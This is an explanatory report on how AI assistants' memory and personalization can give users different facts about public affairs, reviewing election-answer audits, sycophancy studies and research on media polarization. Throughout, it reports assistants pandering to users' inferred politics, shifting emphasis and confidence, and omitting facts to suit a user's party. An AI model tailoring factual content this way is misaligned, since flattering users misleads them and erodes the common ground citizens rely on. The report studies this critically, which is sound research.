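# Keeping a shared base of facts when AI assistants answer each user differently

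## What is a shared factual baseline, and how can an assistant weaken it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and about half of American adults now use one. Many assistants have memory, which carries information from a user's earlier conversations into later answers, and other ways of tailoring answers to the user. Personalization is any change in an assistant's answer caused by information it has or infers about the user. Much of it is welcome, since a schoolchild and a heating engineer who ask how a heat pump works need different explanations. But people also ask assistants about public affairs, where differences between answers can affect people other than those who asked.

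An assistant that answers each user differently may weaken the shared factual baseline, which is the set of factual claims that most members of a public can take as common ground when they disagree about what to do. Voters who disagree about a tax cut have such a baseline if they accept roughly what it cost and who received the money. They don't have to share values, and they can still disagree about whether the money would have been better spent on schools, because no figure settles that. They don't have to read the same wording either. Someone who reads a tabloid and someone who reads the central bank's bulletin can both come away knowing the inflation rate.

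No public has ever had a complete shared baseline, and people got their news from rival papers long before software. But a newspaper reader can buy the other paper and see what it printed. Two people who ask the same assistant the same question have no similar way to check each other's answers, and they may not suspect that the answers differ.

### Five ways for two answers to differ

Suppose a city raises its bus fare and two residents ask an assistant how it went. The answers may contradict each other, with one resident told that ridership fell and the other that it rose. The assistant may also select different true facts, telling one resident that ridership fell by 4% and the other that revenue rose by 6%. If both answers include both figures, the emphasis can still differ, with the lost riders in the first line of one and the last clause of the other. The assistant may express more confidence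 to one resident, saying that the higher fare caused the fall, while telling the other that it is a possible cause. The answers can also rest on different sources, such as the transport agency for one and a passengers' campaign for the other, which affects what each resident reads next.

A fact-checker who reviews answers one at a time will catch the contradiction and perhaps the overconfidence, but will miss the selection of different facts, because every sentence in both answers is true. Selection may harm common ground more than contradiction does, since two people with conflicting numbers at least know there is something to look up.

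Cross-user factual consistency means that an answer's factual content does not change with user traits that are irrelevant to the question. An Iowan and a Texan who ask about their own Senate race should read about different candidates, because their state determines which race they mean. But a Democrat and a Republican in the same Iowa town should get the same facts about a given candidate.

An assistant's answers can be consistent and still be wrong or politically slanted. If it gives everyone in Ohio the same wrong election date, its answers are consistent but useless. If it answers every resident's question about the bus fare by discussing the revenue and never the riders, its answers all have the same slant, meaning that they favour one political side through their claims or through what they stress.

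Real answers can fail in more than one of these ways at once. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on 151,872 answers from seven AI products to common voter questions before the American midterm elections. The analysis found wrong and outdated information about voting and candidates, and significant gaps between the answers to English and Spanish questions. Unlike an error given to every user, the language gap is a failure of consistency as well as accuracy, because the language of a question doesn't affect who is on the ballot.

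### How a user's traits reach the answer

A language model's answer depends on its training and on one long text, the prompt. So the way to trace a trait's influence is to check what the product adds to the prompt around the user's question.

Memory adds the most detail about the user to a prompt. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by researchers at Princeton University, explains that ChatGPT's memory system synthesizes earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. The steps are easier to see in research systems than in commercial products. The program extracts statements about the user from past conversations and stores them. When the user asks a new question, it finds the stored statements most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. In the simplest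 design that *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes, the program joins memory directly to the question; a more careful design first checks the question for cues about how to use memory. The same paper warns that memories are often sparse and fragmentary, which leaves the model with an oversimplified label for the user. For example, the model could assign a user a lasting political identity based on one request for help with a campaign speech.

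The instructions for using those memories matter as much as the memories themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use memory, includes two sets of instructions written for research, one milder and one more aggressive. The milder set allows personal framing and examples on factual questions "even if the core answer is the same for everyone". Under the aggressive set, the model is to "tailor examples, emphasis, and framing to the user's known profile", on factual questions too. The milder wording implies a factual core, the claims that an answer should contain for every user, whatever its style or examples. The aggressive wording also calls for changes in emphasis, which can leave two users with different pictures of the same events.

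Personalization can make an assistant's answers less accurate as well as change their framing. In an experiment in *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), larger language models taught smaller ones the answers to factual questions that the small models could not answer alone. The small models taught by personalized models were on average 10.5% less accurate than those taught by standard models. The small models stood in for human users, so the size of the loss may not be the same for people.

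Custom instructions are a second route. The user writes them once in the settings, and the product adds them to every conversation. They might say "keep it short," "explain things simply," or "I'm a conservative and don't want a lecture." Account data is a third route. The Center for Information Technology Policy notes that even with memory off, models often have access to the user's full name, rough location and usage data. The name can suggest the user's sex and ethnicity, and the location how they are likely to vote.

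Users also disclose things about themselves through the wording of their questions, even on a new account with every personalization setting off. Someone who asks whether the tariffs have "hurt working families" reveals something different from someone who asks whether they have "brought the factories back." These cues can also affect which sources the assistant uses. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and the model writes the search query. If the prompt mentions a farm, the query may mention farming, and the answer will then rest on whatever pages come back.

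All of these routes carry information about the user into the prompt. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what it predicts they want to hear, helps explain why that information skews the answer. Developers train a model partly by having people, or other models trained on people's judgements, compare pairs of answers, then adjusting it to make the preferred kind more likely. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Over many comparisons, the model can learn that agreeing with an opinion hinted at in the text scores better. This can happen without anyone writing a rule about politics, so a memory feature can have political effects its designers never intended, because it gives the model more hints about the user's opinions.

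### Why one user gets different answers

Two answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the user. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The product turns these scores into probabilities, usually by making the probability of token i proportional to exp(z_i / T), where the temperature T controls how often lower-scoring tokens are chosen. It then draws a token at random. Even if the most likely token has a 98% chance at every step, a 300-token answer will consist entirely of the most likely tokens only about once in 430 attempts (0.98 to the power of 300 is about 0.0023). Each token also depends on those before it, so an answer that happens to open with "Prices" will continue differently from one that opens with "Revenue".

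A difference between two people's answers doesn't prove personalization, because random sampling can also make answers differ. The noise floor is the difference that sampling alone produces between two answers to the same user and question. Excess divergence is the average difference between answers to different users, minus the noise floor. If two neighbours' answers lie 0.30 apart on some scale, and repeated answers to either neighbour lie 0.25 apart, only the remaining 0.05 can be attributed to personalization. To make this comparison in their field audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts, the Princeton researchers sent every question four times per account, twice with personalization on and twice with it off.

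Random variation in answers weakens a shared baseline, because two citizens who receive different facts by chance don't share those facts. But chance scatters the gaps across the whole population, whereas personalization can make them follow party or region, so that people in the same camp miss the same facts.

### One question in two accounts

Two people might each ask an assistant, from their own accounts, a question used in the Princeton audit, "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The first is a soybean grower in Iowa who once asked for help with a brother-in-law's speech to the county Republicans, and whose custom instructions ask for short answers. The second owns a bicycle shop in Maine, has drafted leaflets for a Democratic campaign, and likes detail.

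In the first account, the product retrieves information about the farm and the speech, and the model searches for tariffs and agriculture. In the second, the product retrieves information about the shop and the leaflets, and the model searches for import costs. The answers below and the economics in them are invented.

| What differs | The grower's answer | The shop owner's answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
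| Style | Four sentences | A page with headings | Serves the user |
| Example | Soybean exports | Imported bicycle parts | Serves the user, if both answers also give the national picture |
| Sources | A farming paper | A business daily | Harmless while the claims match |
| Selection | Customs revenue rose; nothing on consumer prices | Consumer prices rose; nothing on revenue | Removes common ground |
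| Emphasis | Opens with new factories | Opens with closed shops | Removes some common ground, even if both answers mention both |
| Confidence | The effect on prices is "disputed" | The effect on prices is "clear" | Removes common ground |
| Contradiction | Foreign exporters pay most of the cost | American buyers pay most of the cost | Removes common ground |

A rough test for each row is whether the two people, after reading their answers, could argue about whether the tariffs are worth it without first having to argue about what happened. The soybeans and the bicycle parts pass because each is an extra detail that one person could mention to the other as news. The missing prices and the missing revenue fail because each person knows only one side of a trade-off and assumes it is complete.

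Emphasis is the hard case because every answer has to put something first. Suppose other countries have retaliated against American crops. Opening an answer about tariffs with soybean exports is sensible when the user is a farmer, but it also tilts the answer against the tariffs. An assistant that ignored party entirely would still tilt answers along partisan lines wherever occupation or region correlates with politics. In the Princeton audit, too, the partisan differences seemed to come from what answers emphasized, with no substantial differences in sources or tone.

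### How many people ask assistants about politics

Chatbots are widely used, but mostly not for politics. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*) and found that 49% use chatbots. Of all adults, 42% use them to search for information and 13% use them to get news. News use appears to be growing. In August 2025, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, according to the Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) put that share at 19% in July 2026, though some of the rise may come from the change of pollster.

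The Center for Information Technology Policy gives a range of 8% to 40% for the share of American adults who use chatbots for election information. The 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The policy center attributes the 8% to Pew's June report, but that report has no election figure. The 8% comes from a later Pew survey, which asked 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18 about using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

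That question is narrow, covering one kind of tool and one set of elections, and it was asked weeks before the vote. Broader questions count many more people. In April, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that about 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44% do at least occasionally. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a survey that counts those summaries will get a much higher figure than one that asks only about chatbots. Broader wording is therefore the most likely explanation for the 40%. The 8% is the better estimate of deliberate chatbot use for the midterms, and the 40% is closer to the share of people who encounter AI in some form when they get political information.

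Browsing records also suggest that few people deliberately use AI for voting information. The Shorenstein Center's *Where People Saw Voting Information for the 2026 Elections* (2026) tracked the desktop browsing of 2,462 adults for nine weeks before the vote. Three quarters visited a generative AI service, but only 5% came across terms there about how and where to vote. The tracking left out phones and apps and counted AI search summaries as search engine use, so AI's true reach was probably wider.

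Roughly 20 million American adults, or 8%, use AI chatbots for election information. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that, in Pew's October survey, 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, and 71% checked things they had heard or read elsewhere. Consistency matters most for this last group, because a fact check can settle a dispute between two people only if both would get the same result.

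## Do assistants tell different users different things?

Assistants do tell different users different things, but the political differences that researchers have measured in ordinary accounts are small. The best evidence is the Center for Information Technology Policy's field audit of ChatGPT, which ran from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections. Audits with simulated partisans have found much bigger differences, partly because they measure different things and partly because few real people argue with a chatbot for as long as the simulated users do.

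### The Princeton field audit

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first answered a survey about their party, ideology, feelings toward both parties and Senate vote. ChatGPT never received those answers, so any information it had about a participant's politics came from that person's ChatGPT account. A browser extension then sent the questions through each participant's account and recorded the replies.

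Political scientists on the project chose the questions. Some were about where the Senate candidates stood on an issue such as corporate corruption. Others were about the current administration (the tariff question was one of these) or about local election news, such as what had happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron. In the rest, the user named a top concern, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for.

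Each participant got four answers to every question, two with memory on and two with it off. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge saw the four answers together, in random order, with no labels showing which had used memory.

A consistent bias in the AI judges should matter little here, because the researchers compare answers with memory on and off. A judge that rates everything half a point too Republican makes the same error in both conditions, so the error cancels out. The blinding is a bigger concern, because some answers reveal that memory was on. An answer that mentions the user's farm has probably drawn on memory, and a judge might rate it as more slanted for that reason. Participants could hide personal details before they shared their answers,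 which removes some of these clues but probably not all.

The researchers calculated the effect of memory on slant as

*average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers in the same setting*

Subtracting the second term removes the baseline noise. Both answers in each pair go to the same person, so the result measures how memory changes one user's answers. Measuring the difference between two users' answers takes a further calculation. The audit also cannot detect the influence of the user's name and rough location, because ChatGPT often has access to them in both settings.

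The gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers without memory (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory were also, on average, 0.10 standard deviations more favorable to the user's own party, whether Democratic or Republican, though the evidence for this shift is weaker (p < 0.05). Memory changed slant most on questions about news.

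The judges counted only two outright recommendations of a candidate in ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, which is poor evidence that memory makes endorsements more likely. If half of the answers used memory, that would happen by chance one time in four.

The center published two examples of the shift. The answer to an Ohio Republican whose main concern was prescription drug prices scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. With memory, the answer to a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy moved from 0 to −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Both answers moved toward the user's party, but the Ohio answer became more balanced. These changes of 1.5 and 3 points are many times the average.

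Comparing the 0.12 with the 0.10 suggests that memory affects answers unevenly. Suppose repeat answers to one user are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, on the same scale as the other figures. Two such answers differ by 0.564 on average. If memory moved every answer 0.10 toward the user's party, the average gap would rise only to 0.570, because the shift would widen some gaps and narrow others. A uniform shift therefore would not explain an increase of 0.12. Memory may move a few answers a long way, move some away from the user's party, or make answers more variable.

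All of these figures are preliminary and may change. The Center for Information Technology Policy reposted its analysis on November 18 with the same numbers and the same warning, and is preparing a fuller report with additional audits. The shift toward the user's party is the figure most likely to change substantially, because 160 people is a small sample for measuring such a small effect.

### How large is a shift of 0.10?

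If Democrats' answers move 0.10 standard deviations one way and Republicans' move 0.10 the other, the two averages end up 0.20 standard deviations apart, or about a sixth of a point on the judges' scale. If both sets of answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the two distributions overlap by about 92%. The overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

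With a difference this size, a randomly drawn answer given to a Republican would be more Republican-leaning than one given to a Democrat about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. So two neighbours of opposite parties who compared a single pair of answers would learn almost nothing about personalization.

The gap matters more for strongly slanted answers. On the same assumptions, about 2.9% of Democrats and 1.8% of Republicans would get an answer slanted at least two standard deviations toward the Democrats, so strongly slanted answers would be about 60% more common among supporters of the party they favor. They would be rare in both groups, but with roughly 20 million adults asking chatbots about an election, many people would still get one.

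The 92% overlap is a rough estimate. Ratings on a seven-point scale aren't normally distributed, and the calculation assumes that both parties' answers shift equally and would match with memory off. Some questions also attract more slanted answers than others. If the standard deviation includes that variation, answers to any one question vary less than it suggests, and the two parties' answers overlap less. If the spread within a question were half as large, the gap would be 0.40 standard deviations and the overlap about 84%.

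### Audits with simulated partisans

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 play the user in conversations with ChatGPT-4o and Grok. They wrote five political personas, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and three tones of voice (confrontational, curious and affirming), and repeated each combination 100 times. The personas argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. They never stated their ideology outright, but the researchers instructed them to persuade the chatbot in a series of short messages.

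*AI Pandering* (2026) measured whether the chatbot moved toward the persona's view, how similar its wording became, which news sources it recommended, and how confident it was in certain facts. Its main finding was that the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. That range is how often they converged, not how far they moved, so it can't be compared directly with a shift of 0.10 standard deviations.

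Bisbee and colleagues had the DeepSeek model both argue with the chatbot and judge whether they had reached agreement. It wrote one codeword if it had convinced the chatbot and another if it never would. Many of the positions were also easy to agree with. The mainstream conservative persona held that elections should be secure and that both parties should trust them, and the centrist held that vaccines are broadly safe. A chatbot can endorse both positions without changing the facts it gives, and it would presumably tell anyone that vaccines are safe. The 60 to 90% figure therefore measures how agreeable the chatbots were, and is weak evidence of how often two users would leave with different facts.

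The factual questions at the end of each conversation allow a better comparison, because the researchers worded them the same way for every persona. Asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT explicitly said "no" in about 60 to 70% of answers to the extreme conservative persona and over 85% of answers to centrists and liberals. Grok did so in about 75% of answers to liberals and 65% of answers to extreme conservatives. On the main cause of global warming, ChatGPT's answers showed no ideological pattern and Grok's only a slight one. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, both chatbots said no in over 90% of answers for almost every persona.

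Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots adapt when a question leaves room to hedge. When asked about voting, a chatbot can acknowledge "concerns" before reporting that investigations found no evidence. A question about whether vaccines do more harm than good leaves less room for this, and companies have strong reasons to avoid medical misinformation. This explanation seems plausible, but three questions are too few to test it.

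Much of the apparent conflict between the two audits comes from their use of different units. Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, puts the gap on the voting question on roughly the same scale as the Princeton result. It is calculated as 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. For 85% against 60 to 70%, h is between 0.36 and 0.57, about two to three times the 0.20 that the Princeton shift implies between the parties. The voting gap is between the most extreme conservative persona and all those from the centre leftwards.

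The rest of the gap probably comes from the conversations themselves. Before the factual question, the chatbot's prompt already contained a long argument in which the persona had defended one worldview throughout. In the Princeton audit, the question came without an argument, and the chatbot's only hints of the user's politics were whatever its memory had kept. Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbot's wording grew closer to the persona's as the conversation went on. They call their estimates upper limits because the personas expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users would. The audits also tested different versions of ChatGPT, which may account for part of the gap.

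The Princeton setting is closer to ordinary use. Bisbee and colleagues provide some of the evidence for this themselves. They found that most political conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language chatbot conversations, are brief, often a single question and answer. Their audit is a better guide to what happens when someone argues politics with a chatbot at length. People who do this are probably a minority, but they may also be the most attached to their views.

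The same collection shows a weaker form of adaptation in real conversations. The researchers scored 7,674 of them for partisan vocabulary, such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker", from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). They excluded requests to argue for one side. For each one-point rise in the user's score, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32, and the pattern held among conversations on the same topic. But a chatbot may repeat a user's term just because it is answering the question as worded. The scores also measure only vocabulary, which can colour an answer without changing its facts. The conversations date from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

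### What the model needs to know about the user

The early studies told the model the user's politics, so it didn't have to infer them. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (June 2023), Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then had it describe presidential candidates, senators and news outlets 100 times each for each party, without asking it to tailor anything. Descriptions were generally warmer when the politician belonged to the user's party. The most negative description of Donald Trump, written for a Democrat, mentioned two impeachments, and the most positive, written for a Republican, left them out. Those are the extremes of 200 descriptions, so they show that a model can omit facts to suit the user's party, but not that it often does.

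*Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots on 333 opinions for and against causes such as feminism and legal abortion. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.6 to 6.2. The tendency extends beyond American politics. La Banca (2026) reported for the Brazilian news service Agência FAPESP that researchers at the State University of Campinas found models mirroring a user's political views once told what those views were.

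Real users seldom state their party, and how closely a model mirrors their views seems to depend heavily on what it can infer about their politics. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then generated political explanations with and without each student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Adding the history raised these ratings only where the model had inferred the student's politics correctly, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The students judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%.

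The Princeton average of 0.10 covers all accounts, so it probably understates the shift for people who often talk to ChatGPT about politics. If ChatGPT's answers shifted only for users whose party it could infer, and it could infer the party of 71% of users, the average shift for those users would be 0.14. If it could infer the party of only 45%, the shift would be 0.22. Those percentages come from other models and other people, so the figures are only illustrative.

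Jain and colleagues also tested personal advice, where the effect of memory varied widely between models. A memory profile of the user raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but caused no significant change in GPT 5.1. This shows that a model can have a user's history in its prompt without becoming more sycophantic, at least about personal problems.

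Some models also became more agreeable when the added text was a synthetic conversation unrelated to the user. Agreement rose by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When an audit compares a prompt full of history with an empty one, the difference may therefore come from the extra text rather than the user's traits. The Princeton figure of 0.12 is open to this objection. The shift toward the user's own party is much less open to it, because extra text alone wouldn't move Democrats' answers one way and Republicans' the other. That shift is therefore better evidence on whether answers depend on who is asking, even though it is statistically weaker.

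Even a prompt with no history may not give a neutral baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that standard political bias questionnaires partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to the kind of person it infers is asking. These questionnaires usually place leading models on the left. Some of that lean may be a response to researchers, in which case the "default" answer is also tailored to a particular user.

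Users may not notice any of this. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites a 2026 study by Chang and Chen as evidence that personalization affects a chatbot's responses even when it doesn't refer to the personal information directly. Personalization also doesn't necessarily change how people feel about the assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from models with and without personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed came mainly from repeated use, not personalization. The trial didn't compare factual content, so it isn't evidence for or against the Princeton result.

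Evidence on traits other than politics is thinner. Gardner reported gaps between English and Spanish election answers, which show that language matters, but the Princeton audit couldn't isolate the effect of a name. Two users may also get different answers just because they ask a month apart. Kulp (2025) reported in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that chatbots' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted during the 2024 campaign, and that the models were "sensitive to steering". A newer MIT project is studying the 2026 elections, but its researchers told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy.

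### Which of the five kinds of difference have researchers documented?

Evidence from real accounts best supports differences in emphasis, though only indirectly. The Princeton researchers tentatively attribute the extra slant to emphasis, but a slant rating can't distinguish emphasis from selection. For example, an answer about tariffs that leaves out consumer prices and one that mentions them in its last line might both be rated +1. Lazovich's examples show that selection can happen when a model is given the user's party. How often it happens in real accounts is unknown, and measuring it would require checking each answer against a list of facts.

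Confidence differed in the simulated conversations, most clearly on the 2020 election and barely at all on vaccines. The Princeton results don't include a separate measure of confidence, so it's unclear whether an ordinary user's memory has the same effect.

The two kinds of audit produced different results on sources. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy found that ChatGPT's answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter, but it considers the overall difference in sources insubstantial. The differences were large with simulated users. Of all the times Grok recommended a news outlet that the ratings company AllSides places on the left, 60% were to the extreme liberal persona and 3% to the extreme conservative one. But those personas had shown their politics at length before they got a reading list, whereas the Princeton audit counted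 the sources ChatGPT cited when answering other kinds of questions.

There is less evidence for outright contradiction than for any other kind of difference, and none of these audits establishes that personalization regularly produces it. Even the hedged answers about illegal voting typically also reported that investigations had found no evidence, so a conservative and a liberal who compared answers would find that one was firmer than the other, but not that they gave conflicting facts.

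## Does a divided supply of information divide what people believe?

Giving users different answers harms public life only if they come to believe different things and those beliefs make it harder for them to get along or govern together. Social scientists have tested both steps on television, search engines and social media. Using different sources changes people's factual beliefs modestly, and mostly only while they keep using those sources. People's own choices usually divide the news they see more than algorithms do. The evidence that different factual beliefs cause hostility between parties is weak.

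Researchers use "polarization" to mean several things. Factual polarization is a gap in what each party's supporters believe to be true, such as whether crime rose last year. Issue polarization is a gap in the policies they want, and affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters. Each can change without the others. Two neighbours may agree about the crime figures, disagree about prison sentences and still like each other. A study that measures only votes or feelings can therefore miss damage to the shared base of facts.

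### Algorithms and users' own choices

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who could pick all their own news would pick what they already agreed with. They would lose the chance encounters and common experiences that a democracy needs, and like-minded groups would talk themselves into more extreme views. This is known as the echo chamber thesis. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser attributed the problem to algorithms that use people's past behaviour to decide what they see, perhaps without their noticing. During the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got news about the spill and the other got investment information. Assistants with memory fit Pariser's worry better than Sunstein's, because a user can get a slanted answer without choosing a slanted source.

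Later research found little sign of a filter bubble in Google's news results. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the results that appeared on the screens of 276 Americans in 2018 and 459 in 2020, the results they clicked, and the sites they visited overall. The researchers scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans).

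| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in Google's results was about the size of the gap between The Washington Post and The New York Times. The gap in everything people visited was closer to the gap between Fox News and Breitbart. Participants' search terms and demographics largely explained the small differences in their results. But people also choose their search terms, and two people who type different words can get different news from a program that has no other information about them.

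On Facebook, choice and software are harder to separate, because the feed mostly ranks posts from accounts that the user already follows. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed what all active adult users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one in five users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Turning off the ranking doesn't give people a better shared supply of information. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment in which Facebook and Instagram users who saw the newest posts first, without ranking, got more political and more untrustworthy content.

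X, formerly Twitter, is an exception because its algorithm skewed the political content users saw. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that conservative posts were more likely than liberal ones to appear in the algorithmic feed, which also promoted political activists.

People's choice of source can also be less political than the echo chamber thesis assumes. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that features unrelated to politics attract people to partisan channels, and that viewers then get into the habit of watching channels whose slant they don't fully share. Assistants may gain political influence in the same way, since someone who picked one for help with recipes may later ask it about tariffs out of habit.

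### Do different sources change beliefs?

Some of the best evidence that they do comes from an earlier experiment by the same two political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes how Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 people who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week. In September 2020 they offered $15 an hour to a randomly chosen 40% of them to watch CNN instead. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers paid only those who passed quizzes about the programmes. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that participants got an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions right.

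After four weeks, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the CNN group was 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better. The CNN group was also 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Its members' attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

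Broockman and Kalla attribute these changes to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports the facts that help its side and leaves out those that don't. Fox viewers heard little about how American infection rates compared with other countries'. CNN viewers heard little about the Trump administration's part in getting Israel, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates to normalize relations. The experiment can't isolate the effect of this selection, because the networks also differed in emphasis and in the claims they made.

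The changes didn't last. Two months later most participants had gone back to watching Fox, and Lempinen reports that their old opinions had returned. The researchers think partisan coverage keeps "replenishing" its viewers' beliefs. If so, one slanted answer from an assistant matters much less than the same slant repeated every week for years.

Cable television gives some idea of how small, regular amounts of exposure add up. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used the fact that local cable companies put Fox News at different channel numbers, and that people watch channels with low numbers more. A channel number one standard deviation lower added about 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week. Among the people whose viewing changed, those minutes raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points. Companies don't seem to have given Fox lower numbers because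 an area was already Republican, since the numbers didn't predict how counties had voted before Fox existed, or how much local satellite subscribers, who had a separate nationwide line-up, watched Fox.

That estimate can't be scaled up in proportion to viewing time. If every 2.5 minutes a week added 0.3 points, 5.8 hours would swing votes by about 40 points, but the CNN experiment found no effect on votes. The two studies cover different people and periods. Channel numbers rarely change, so the cable viewers probably watched the extra minutes for years, while the Fox regulars had firm views and watched CNN for only a month.

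Martin and Yurukoglu also modelled how viewing and ideology reinforce each other. In their model, a channel can shift viewers toward its ideology, and viewers can prefer channels close to their own views. When both happen, viewers move toward their channel's ideology, like the channel more and watch more of it. Over ten simulated years, this raised an index of ideological polarization by about 2.5%, similar to the trend in American survey data, although the survey trend is too noisy to rule out no change. When viewers had no preference for like-minded channels, they watched both sides, extreme views became rarer and the whole public moved toward Fox's ideology. So in this model, slanted news polarizes people only if each side gets its own slant. The study measured ideology and votes, so it doesn't show how much viewers' factual beliefs changed.

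### Why the social media experiments seem to disagree

Experiments on Facebook have mostly found no sign that a divided supply of information divides what people believe. For three months around the 2020 election, Nyhan and colleagues showed 23,377 consenting users about a third less content from like-minded sources. This had no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including belief in false claims, ideological extremity and affective polarization. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

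However, the treatment was mild as a test of political information. Political content made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and like-minded sources supplied about 55% of that political content. Removing a third of the like-minded political content changes only a little over 1% of what a user sees. The researchers deliberately reduced non-political posts too, because these can carry political cues, but seeing fewer holiday photos is unlikely to change anyone's factual beliefs. Most of the replacement content came from sources on neither side, so users saw only modestly more from the opposing side.

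Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved political opinions in a conservative direction, by about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations according to PsyPost. Switching the algorithm off did not cause a matching shift in the other direction. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. This may be why the Meta experiments, which switched an algorithm off for people who had used it for years, found no political effects.

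The effect sizes are also easier to reconcile than the headlines make them seem, because a study that rules out effects above 0.12 can easily miss one of 0.08. But X's algorithm moved opinions in one overall direction, and self-reported partisanship didn't change. This result shows that software can shift what people think about current issues, not that it splits users into camps.

Leaving a platform has mixed effects on knowledge. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid a random 27% of their participants to stay off one of the two platforms for six weeks. Leaving Facebook did not significantly change people's scores on an overall index of knowledge. Secondary analyses suggest that they knew less general news, but may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online. *Facebook increases political knowledge,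 reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, also found that leaving Facebook reduced knowledge of the news.

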